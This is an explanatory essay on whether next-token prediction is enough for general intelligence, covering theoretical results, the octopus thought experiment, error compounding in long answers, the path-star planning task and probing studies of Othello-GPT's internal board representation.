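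The theoretical limit of both prediction and compression is Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of averaging the predictions of all possible programs, with more weight for shorter ones. Suppose that the true source of the text is a program q of L bits, which has a starting weight of 2^(−L). The probability S(x) that the method gives to a whole text x includes q's share, so it can never be less than that share:

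S(x) ≥ 2^(−L) × q(x)

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about loss:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + L

The left side is the method's total loss on the text. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the true source from the start. The method therefore loses at most L extra bits, however long the text is. If L is a million bits, the excess over a billion tokens averages at most 0.001 bits per token. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) adds that the method's predictions converge with probability one to the true probabilities, if a computer could in principle calculate them.

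The result supports the sufficiency claim because the ideal predictor starts with no knowledge of physics or people, yet would learn as much about the source as the sequence allows. However, no program can run Solomonoff induction, and Chedid warns that the guarantee does not automatically extend to transformers. A transformer has a finite set of weights and does not search through all possible programs, so its training may produce a much worse predictor than the ideal one.

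### Learning from worked steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there are training texts from which even a linear next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. People can train such a predictor in practice, and it is far simpler than a transformer. It multiplies each earlier token by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks the token with the highest score.

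Such a predictor can do very little in a single step. It can't even compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. To do so, it would need to score the inputs 01 and 10 above some threshold and 00 and 11 below it. But in a weighted sum, the scores for 01 and 10 add up to the same total as the scores for 00 and 11, so this is impossible.

The difficulty disappears if the predictor may write down one intermediate token, c, before it answers.

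| a | b | c = 1 if a + b is at least 1.5 | Answer = 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both steps are linear. The predictor gains its extra power by turning the first step's score into a 0 or 1 and using the result as input to the second. A long enough chain of simple steps like these can carry out any program.

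Intermediate steps also make learning easier. Suppose a learner has to say whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. If the training data contain only the inputs and final answers, the number of training steps that common methods need grows exponentially with n. If the data also include the intermediate steps, the learner can predict each one as a token, and each prediction is easy. The number of intermediate tokens a linear predictor needs then grows only with the logarithm of n. More powerful predictors can use fewer intermediate tokens on some problems, but Malach shows that training them may take much more computation.

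He tested the idea on multiplying four-digit numbers. His network had 775 million weights and no attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. He trained it on examples that spelled out long multiplication step by step, and it got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right. GPT-4, a much larger model without this special training, had scored 5.3 per cent in an earlier study. Newer models have made the comparison obsolete, but it shows how much can depend on whether the training text includes the intermediate steps.

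The theorem's main weakness as an argument about real models is its assumption that suitable texts exist. Malach generates the texts in his proof by running the program that the predictor is supposed to learn. Anyone who could do that for general intelligence would already have a generally intelligent program. He accepts that data with enough intermediate steps may be "costly, or even impossible" to get. He therefore concludes only that if some program could achieve AGI, then in theory a simple next-token predictor could learn to do the same from the right data.

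Human writing contains some of the steps, for example in textbooks and worked solutions, but it leaves out most of what people think before they write, and the physics professor's silence is a typical gap. Malach's result therefore refutes the objection that a system producing one token at a time is too simple to reason, but it doesn't show that human writing is enough to teach such a system to reason.

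### Intelligence as prediction

Some researchers make the stronger claim that intelligence is prediction. In neuroscience, predictive processing theories describe the brain as constantly predicting the signals from the senses and using the errors to correct itself. When someone picks up an empty milk carton that they thought was full, their arm jerks upwards because their brain had predicted a heavier one. Friston, whose theory Chen cites, extends the idea to movement, proposing that the brain can reduce an error either by revising its prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true.

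Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived with the first language models, applies this idea to machines in *What is Intelligence?* (2025). He writes that nobody expected training an excellent next-word predictor to produce "a real AI", but that this seemingly happened in 2021 with Google's LaMDA. The result is less surprising if brains evolved to predict the future, as some neuroscientists have long believed. The Poggio Lab at MIT summarises his thesis as the view that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and that this property extends from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. On this account, language models have real intelligence rather than an imitation of it.

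The thesis needs some restriction, because a tide table forecasts high water years ahead more accurately than any unaided person, and nobody calls it intelligent. A defender can answer that an intelligent predictor must predict many kinds of events and learn from its mistakes. That is reasonable, but it makes range and learning part of what makes a predictor intelligent, and a model could be strong in one and weak in the other.

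Even if the brain is a prediction machine, it learns from much more than text. Sutskever argues that enough text can make up for missing senses. He estimates that a person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime, so people depend heavily on their eyes. Facts about colour also get into writing, but slowly, and a network that reads trillions of words can collect them. He describes the relation between seeing and reading as an exchange rate, and declines to call anything impossible to learn from text alone. His argument is plausible for colours, which people mention all the time, but less convincing for skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg.

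### From perfect predictors to real ones

The mathematics of the loss shows what a perfect predictor would have to do, but real models are imperfect, and the average loss can hide a serious failure. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires reasoning, and that a model that can't reason has a loss 3 bits higher on each of those tokens. Its average loss is only 0.003 bits per token higher. If the average is about 2 bits, that is an increase of 0.15 per cent, so two models could have almost the same loss even if only one could reason.

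The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* describes an extreme version of this problem. Most of the abilities people associate with AGI might depend on the last sliver of loss above the entropy of text. A model could then predict text almost as well as possible and still lack them.

Developers can forecast how the loss will fall as models grow. Williamson gives the usual form of these "scaling laws":

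loss = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the entropy of the text, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. If α were 0.3, ten times as many weights would halve the second term. The formula predicts the loss, but not which abilities a model will have at that loss.

Over ten trillion tokens of training text, the 0.003 bits also add up to 30 billion bits, or slightly less than four gigabytes. A method of reasoning that takes fewer bits than that to write down would save more than it adds to the compressed text. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) explains scaling laws by the structure of natural data, which contain many regularities, from common to increasingly rare. If so, a growing model should learn the common ones first and the rarer ones later. Williamson shows a similar progression within a single training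 run of a small transformer on Shakespeare. When prompted with "To be or not", it produced near-random letters after 200 training steps, mostly real words after 1,000, and lines that could pass for bad Shakespeare after 2,400.

But rewarding reasoning doesn't guarantee that training will produce it, especially if there is an easier way to get most of the reward. A model trained on many detective novels may learn that the first suspect is usually innocent and that the culprit is often someone helpful. Suppose these patterns let it give the right name a probability of 0.4. Its loss then falls from 3.32 bits to 1.32, even though it hasn't used the clues. Working out the answer would reduce the loss by only another 1.17 bits. If the novel is famous, the training data may also include a review that gives away the ending. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of reasoning until someone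 has ruled out these shortcuts.

Small differences in prediction can still matter a great deal when a model is used. During training, the model always predicts from the correct earlier text, but when it writes, it builds on its own output, including any mistakes. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, calculates that a process of 1,000 steps succeeds only 36.8 per cent of the time if each step is 99.9 per cent reliable. At 99.99 per cent, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole process fail, which is too pessimistic for a system that can check its work. Even so, a slight fall in the loss could turn a model that usually fails at long arguments into one that usually completes them.

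Sutskever has never been as confident about real models as his detective story might suggest. He told Huang that the reasoning of GPT-4, released the day before, was not yet at the level of its other abilities, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to using such networks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the approach would go "really, really far" but was probably not quite the form that AGI would take. He was more critical in a later episode, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, where he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. Someone can accept that perfect prediction would require understanding and still think, as he seems to, that larger models trained in the same way won't achieve it.

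### Prediction and choice

Even a perfect forecast does not determine what to do. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and someone loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting soaked. Going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so it is better to take it. For someone who minds getting wet less, and loses only 2 points by it, the expected loss is 0.6, so it is better to leave the umbrella at home. Both people have the same forecast but choose differently because they want different things. When a choice involves many steps, the agent also has to search through possible plans, which is why AIXI adds rewards and planning to its ideal predictor.

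Friston tries to derive goals from prediction. One objection is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprises could sit in a dark, silent room until it starved. Defenders reply that animals have built-in expectations of being warm and well fed, so a starving animal would have large prediction errors. But if an animal will act to fulfil an expectation however strong the evidence against it, that expectation is a goal.

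A language model can take on goals from the text it continues. People write down plans, strategies and chess games, and to predict the next move of a player who wants to win, a model has to find a move that helps that player win. A base model can do this for either player, and for a burglar as well as a detective, depending on the text it is given. In that sense, prediction can produce planning, but it doesn't give the model any reason to prefer one plan to another.

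Post-training supplies the preference, and people disagree about what else it adds. Sutskever said in 2023 that this stage communicates to the network what its developers want it to be, rather than teaching it new knowledge. If Anyone Builds It puts more weight on reinforcement learning, which trains a model to steer towards results. For example, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, but it will often change the punchline because it was trained not to swear. The more of a model's ability to plan and solve problems comes from this later training, the less of that ability next-token prediction explains.

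## The case that prediction is not enough

Few critics dispute that a perfect predictor of text would have to reason. Most of their objections concern the models that training produces, or the text they are trained on. The most common objection is the stronger claim that a system that predicts tokens could not be reasoning at all.

### What a training objective implies

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot be reasoning, however good its answers look, because it only predicts tokens. They say this argument ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, such as answers that people prefer. They also say it treats the objective a system was trained on as a complete description of what the system does.

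In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander illustrates the second mistake with human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about having children. A monk can even choose celibacy with a brain shaped by that process. Alexander thinks that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses several levels of description, each of which has a counterpart in people.

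| Level | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The outer process that does the designing | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| The learning rule | Predict the next sensation | Predict the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of tigers, rules of arithmetic | Probably a world model and similar rules |
| How the hardware does it | Strange patterns of activity in neurons | Strange geometry in the network's numbers |

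Alexander admits that his comparison with evolution is slightly off, because the table pairs evolution with AI companies. Next-token training is closer to the brain's prediction of its sensory input. That comparison is more exact, but it depends on predictive processing, a theory about the brain, whereas it is well established that evolution shaped people.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that people also use models as parts of larger systems. A program can treat the model's output as an instruction to search a database or run some code, and put the result into the next prompt. Each call to the model still yields only predictions of the next token, but the loop as a whole can steer a process towards a result, just as someone can play chess by post while only writing letters.

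These replies show that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it could still be true. Evolution also shaped the brains of fish, which can't do algebra. Whether a model reasons depends partly on what reasoning is. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, and it is hard to establish that a model does this. Nicholas Shea draws a less demanding distinction between associations that depend on particular words, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", and rules that work the same way whatever their subject, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Next-token training rewards either kind of process if it predicts well, so we can't tell from the objective alone which kind a model uses.

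The objective can still shape the resulting model, much as evolution left people with a taste for sugar. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can fail on variations of the old trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A likely reason is that the usual version is so common in their training text. People have a related weakness, since they are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Knowing how a model learned therefore helps predict its mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether the model reasons.

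### The octopus

Another argument is that text alone does not teach a system what words refer to. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

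Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the forms of a language and something outside it, typically what the speaker wants to communicate. Training text consists only of forms, so they conclude that a model cannot learn meaning from it. Someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language would have a similar problem, since every definition leads only to more unknown words. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two people and learns to imitate one of them, but it eventually gives a bad answer. The man in Searle's Chinese Room answers perfectly, so the octopus story, unlike Searle's, supports a claim about performance as well as meaning.

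One reply is that the patterns in text depend on what the text means. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) turns this observation into a proof about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

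The proof assumes that writers try to be informative, avoid redundancy and prefer short sentences. Let R(x, y) be how often sentence y follows sentence x, divided by how often the text ends after x. The test for whether x entails y is then

score = log R(x, y) − log R(y, y)

The second term covers a writer saying y twice in a row. The length of y makes it less likely in both terms, so the effect of length cancels out. A score of zero means that y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, so x entails y. For example, if writers follow "I have two cats" with "I have a cat" once for every 1,000 times they end the text there, and repeat "I have a cat" at the same rate, the score is zero. If "One is orange" follows "I have two cats" 50 times for every 1,000 endings but follows itself only once per 1,000, the score is log₂ 50, or about 5.6. An ideal predictor would give all these probabilities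 correctly, so someone could use its predictions alone to work out which sentences entail which.

Real writers are less economical than the theory assumes, since people often restate things, sometimes to explain them. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The scores separated entailing pairs of sentences from other pairs better than chance, but on most of the test sets entailed sentences were more likely to follow, whereas the theory predicts that they should be less likely. In published text, the paper found that the five preceding sentences entailed the next one in about 0.24 per cent of cases in Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. If writers always avoided redundancy, this would happen less than once in 20,000 sentences.

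The proof therefore relies on a false assumption about writers, but the experiment supports its more general point that the probabilities carry information about meaning. On the broader test sets, models that predicted text better also tended to separate the pairs better. However, entailment is a relation between sentences, so a reader could learn that having two cats implies having one without knowing what a cat is.

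Some philosophers answer that reference doesn't require experience of the thing. Saul Kripke argued that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because the name has reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to the person who was given it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Millière and Buckner discuss, think a model's words could refer in the same way. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Others hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. For example, the phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though nobody has ever seen one.

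Even if these replies succeed, they don't show that the octopus could help A with the bear. To do that, it needs information about bears and sticks, and whether the messages contain that information doesn't depend on which theory of reference is right. A and B had never discussed bears, but people have written a lot about them. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the other three. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. That answer is sensible, although it assumes the roll is lying on its side. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on images, so the example isn't a pure test of what a model can learn from text. But it is the kind of question the octopus would be expected to fail.

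### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience offers a different reason to doubt that language is enough. In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than for thought. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually in the left half of the brain, that is active when people read, listen or speak but responds little when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Damage to this network can cause aphasia, a loss of language. Some people with severe aphasia can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do sums, play chess and work out what caused an event.

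If people can think without language, fluency and thought are separate abilities, and a machine could have one without the other. Rothschild imagines a "fluent idiot" that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and on topic but doesn't answer the question.

However, the brain evidence concerns where people do their thinking, while a model learns from the results of that thinking. The brain regions that read chess notation may not be involved in choosing a move, but a model that predicts the moves in a written game still has to find good ones. The network might develop separate parts for grammar and chess.

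The separation between language and thought does give a reason to expect gaps in what text can teach. If people don't think in words, they compose their written explanations afterwards, and may leave out or misdescribe how they reached their conclusions. A model trained on such explanations learns what explanations look like. Millière and Buckner cite evidence of a similar gap in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

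Rothschild accepts that people can think without language but argues that language makes general inference much easier. When he wrote in 2024, only AI systems with extensive language training could draw reasonable conclusions across many subjects. He attributes this to language leaving out irrelevant detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes up about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and the passing traffic. A system that learns from video has to work out which details matter, whereas in text a person has already selected them.

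He also says he would be proved wrong if a system trained only on video continued clips in ways that require knowledge of physics and of people's aims, or if a game-playing system with no language training learned new games as quickly as people do. Until then, he thinks the evidence favours text as training material. He is more cautious about what this implies for people, since language models read far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

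### Errors that multiply

Even a model that had learned the right things might be unable to use them in a long answer. LeCun has argued since 2023 that any system that writes one token at a time has this problem. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the range of acceptable ones, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

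At e = 0.01, this is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.7 per cent for 500. The earlier Interconnects calculation for 1,000-step processes uses the same formula.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If a model got 99 answers in every 100 completely right and every token of the remaining one wrong, its error rate per token would be 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of its answers would be perfect, however long they were. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a different point, that most tokens are nearly certain given the earlier text, and that errors concentrate in a few key tokens where the answer could go several ways. If there are k key tokens with an error rate of e₁, and the rest have a much lower rate e₂, the formula becomes

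P(correct) = (1 − e₁)^k × (1 − e₂)^(n − k)

If a 500-token answer has 10 key tokens with an error rate of 5 per cent each, and its other tokens each have an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the whole answer is right 57 per cent of the time. Doubling the answer's length without adding key tokens lowers that figure only to 54 per cent, whereas under LeCun's formula it would fall to about a third.

But concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. If ten key tokens in a 500-token answer each had a 50 per cent chance of error and the rest had none, the average error rate would still be 1 per cent, but the chance of a correct answer would be only 0.1 per cent, lower than LeCun's 0.7 per cent. The reply works only if longer answers don't contain proportionately more hard choices. That may be true of a chatty email but is less likely for a long mathematical proof.

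Dependence between errors can also make matters worse. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it should be easy to predict. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models often got it wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. A possible explanation is that text with one mistake in it is more likely to contain others, as in a careless pupil's homework, and the model continues it accordingly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this kind of carry-over with a simple equation, in which the failure rate at step t is

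q(t) = q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the error rate without earlier errors, and c is how strongly earlier errors affect it. If q is 0.1 per cent and c is 0.01, the error rate rises to 0.27 per cent by step 100 and about 14 per cent by step 500. These values are illustrative, since the paper doesn't estimate either constant from data.

A better reply to LeCun is that a system can correct its mistakes. Models sometimes revise an earlier statement in the middle of an answer, and developers can add a program that checks each step and goes back when one fails. If checking caught nine errors in ten, LeCun's error rate of 1 per cent per token would fall to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer would rise from 0.7 to 61 per cent. This depends on having a reliable check, such as running a piece of code to see whether it works, and there is no equally quick test for a business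 plan.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, 2024) noticed that LeCun's argument assumes training has already produced an accurate predictor, which then goes wrong only in long answers. They looked for a task where training fails to produce an accurate predictor, so that checking its answers afterwards could not help.

Their task uses a graph in which several paths spread out from one central point. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three paths:

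4 → 9 → 1 → 3

4 → 8 → 2 → 7

4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model gets the paths only as a shuffled list of their connections, such as 2–7, 4–5, 9–1, 4–8, 10–6, 1–3, 4–9, 8–2 and 5–10, followed by the start (4) and the goal (7). It has to write the path between them, which is 4, 8, 2, 7. A person can solve this easily by working backwards. The connection that ends in 7 starts from 2, the one that ends in 2 starts from 8, and the one that ends in 8 starts from 4.

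In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher-forcing. This makes most of the answer too easy to predict.

| Part of the answer already given | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the connection that starts with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the connection that starts with 2 |

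Only the choice of 8 requires looking ahead. The model can predict the other tokens with a simple look-up, which it learns quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the look-up, its loss on the later tokens is close to zero, so those tokens no longer help it learn to trace a path.

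That leaves the first choice, which is very hard to learn on its own. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that the model must follow a whole path back to the centre to predict this one token. A mistake at any step leads to an arbitrary place. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four steps, training would have to find one combination out of 10,000, and getting three steps right would reduce the loss no more than getting none right.

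Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 random graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training examples perfectly but did no better than guessing on the new ones. With five paths, for example, they were right about a fifth of the time. This happened with both GPT-2, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different design. To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the trained models a random first step. In nearly every setting, the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

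The models were capable of solving the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards (7, 2, 8, 4), even small models trained from scratch learned it, since every step was then a simple look-up. Tracing the path also gives a lower loss than guessing. With five paths, guessing the first step incurs a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, while tracing the path would incur none. Training still doesn't find the better method. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation. The result is compatible with Malach's proof that simple predictors can learn complex tasks from worked steps, because the training text here doesn't include the useful steps, which would have to come before the first choice.

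Frydenlund reproduced the failure. Removing the easy tokens, so that the model predicts only the first choice, didn't help, so the cheat hurts learning by using up the information in the rest of the answer, not by interfering with the first choice. But when Frydenlund kept each path's connections together and in order, and put the question before the graph, the models learned the task in all 11 training runs for every number of paths from two to five. Part of the difficulty was therefore how the task presented the graph.

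### Changing what the model predicts

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct earlier tokens with blanks during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. By Frydenlund's count, this worked in 5 of 15 experiments. In one of the successful cases, the model learned the end of the path first and worked backwards.

Another remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In the smallest version of the task, predicting two tokens ahead includes predicting the goal. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that this leads a tiny transformer to work backwards from the goal, and finds the same pattern in a larger transformer given five paths. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on the hardest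 graphs tested, while a model that also learned to predict the order in which tokens would appear got every answer right. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) finds that multi-token methods made models worse at predicting the very next token of simple stories, and proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state instead.

Diffusion language models avoid the fixed order. They start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds, so they can fill in the end of a path before the beginning. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths, although training was unstable and results varied between runs. When one variant had to choose the first token based on the text already written, its choice was again no better than a guess.

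Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame next-token prediction for many weaknesses of language models, including their tendency to miscount when asked how many words their reply will contain. They group the alternatives into five families and list DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, among the systems that already use multi-token prediction. They also cite evidence that ordinary models look ahead a little. Researchers could read two or three upcoming tokens from the middle layers of GPT-J, an older model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds a similarly short horizon in models that write out their reasoning, except on tasks with a very regular pattern.

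Nobody knows how often ordinary text resembles the path-star task. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that novels might, because an author may have to decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict, which that past later resolves. A model could learn to write the resolution from the earlier chapters without learning to plan it, and would then produce contrived endings. They present this as a conjecture that would be hard to test. Novels also contain hints, and writers often discuss their plans, whereas the path-star task is designed to give no hints about the first choice.

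The task refutes the claim that, given enough examples, next-token training can teach a network anything it is able to compute. It is a weaker objection to prediction in general, because the successful remedies also train models to predict, though with a target other than the next token.

### Goals and experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He thinks intelligence requires goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as one, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. This objection would also apply to a model that predicted many tokens at once. He also argued that imitation supplies no ground truth. An agent that acts to earn a reward can find out whether its action worked, but a system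 that only imitates can't find out whether it said the right thing. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that imitation could provide prior knowledge for later learning, Sutton replied that without ground truth, nothing determines whether that knowledge is correct.

Next-token training does have a standard of correctness, which is the token that came next in the text. As Sutton says, that token often shows only what someone chose to write, but in an almanac or a laboratory notebook it may also record what happened. A model can therefore learn some facts about outcomes secondhand.

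A model trained only to predict text doesn't learn the results of its own choices. For example, hospital records might show that patients who took a strong drug died more often than those who took a weak one, because doctors gave the strong drug only to the sickest patients. A model that predicts these records well should expect more deaths after the strong drug. A doctor who chose treatments by that forecast would avoid the strong drug even if it saved lives. Giving the two drugs to similar patients at random would show which one saves more lives. Many texts report such trials, and a model can learn from them, but someone has to do the experiment if nobody has tested the question yet.

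Sutton's argument applies most directly to base models. Reinforcement learning in post-training gives a model a goal and checks its answers against outcomes, though how much ability this adds is a separate question. It still doesn't fully meet his demand for learning from experience. As Lin explains, a model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so it doesn't keep learning from the results of its actions.

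LeCun's case for experience begins with the claim that a small child has received as much data through the eyes alone as a language model gets from its training text. In his lectures, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which makes about 115 trillion bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, gets roughly 90 trillion bytes, from text that would take a person more than 100,000 years to read.

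A byte of text usually conveys far more than a byte of vision. Rothschild notes that half a minute of very poor video takes up nearly as much storage as all of *War and Peace*. People blind from birth miss almost all of the data in LeCun's estimate, yet they learn to reason as well as anyone else. LeCun regards the repetition in visual data as useful because it gives a learner regularities to discover. Those regularities may well help a robot learn how objects move, but it doesn't follow that visual data are necessary for understanding law or algebra.

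A camera wouldn't necessarily give a model knowledge of the world either. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for such knowledge. In their view, it depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for getting facts about the world right. Training a model to predict text doesn't obviously do this, but post-training that rewards factual accuracy can.

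In LeCun's proposed design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, a network converts its input into a more abstract description and predicts the description of what is missing or comes next. LeCun doesn't want machines to predict video pixel by pixel, because a scene can continue in too many ways that differ only in trivial details, such as the movement of leaves. Rothschild thinks language already provides this kind of abstraction, and in a note added in 2026 he says that newer systems, including one of Meta's based on LeCun's design, don't significantly change his argument. LeCun thinks machines must learn their own abstractions, because people put only part of what they know into words. His machine would still learn by prediction, but a separate component would score predicted outcomes and choose actions to improve them, which would give the machine the goals that Sutton finds missing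 from language models.

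## Evidence from inside trained models

LeCun wants to build machines around a world model, an internal representation, used by the machine, of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes. A network trained only to predict tokens might develop one without anyone designing it. Researchers can look for one because they can record every number a trained network computes.

### Reading and editing activations

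A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for each token. To find out what information they carry, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the activations alone. For example, if a network is given a list of chess moves, a probe might predict from the network's activations whether a bishop is on a particular square.

A successful probe proves little by itself, because a network's activations may reveal information that has no effect on its predictions. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, though that information plays no part in how the hand works.

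The probe may also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, if the activations contain two bits copied from the input, a probe with a hidden layer can compute their "exclusive or" even if the network never did. A linear probe cannot do this because it only takes a weighted sum. Success with a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the network computed the information, especially if the same kind of probe fails on an untrained network.

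To test whether a network uses the information, researchers need to change its activations partway through the calculation so that they represent something false, such as a bishop on a square that is actually empty, and then let the network finish. If its predictions fit the false position, the network was relying on that representation. A good experiment also includes random changes of a similar size, because any large disturbance can alter the output.

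### The Othello board

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data consisted only of lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. Nothing in it indicated that the squares formed a board, that C4 was next to C5, or that discs could change colour.

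After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because another version, trained without any game that began at C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white.

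| Lowest error rate at any layer | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe recovered the board from the trained network almost perfectly. It performed so badly on the untrained network that it can't have been computing the board from traces of the moves.

Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the network would otherwise partly restore the old board. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could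 produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network cannot have memorized the legal moves for those boards, so it must have used its representation of the board to find them.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained the linear probe's poor result. They found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's. To recover the colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which is another "exclusive or". Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked well, and the researchers could change the network's predictions by adding vectors to its activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on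 Othello and reported that all of them learned the board's layout.

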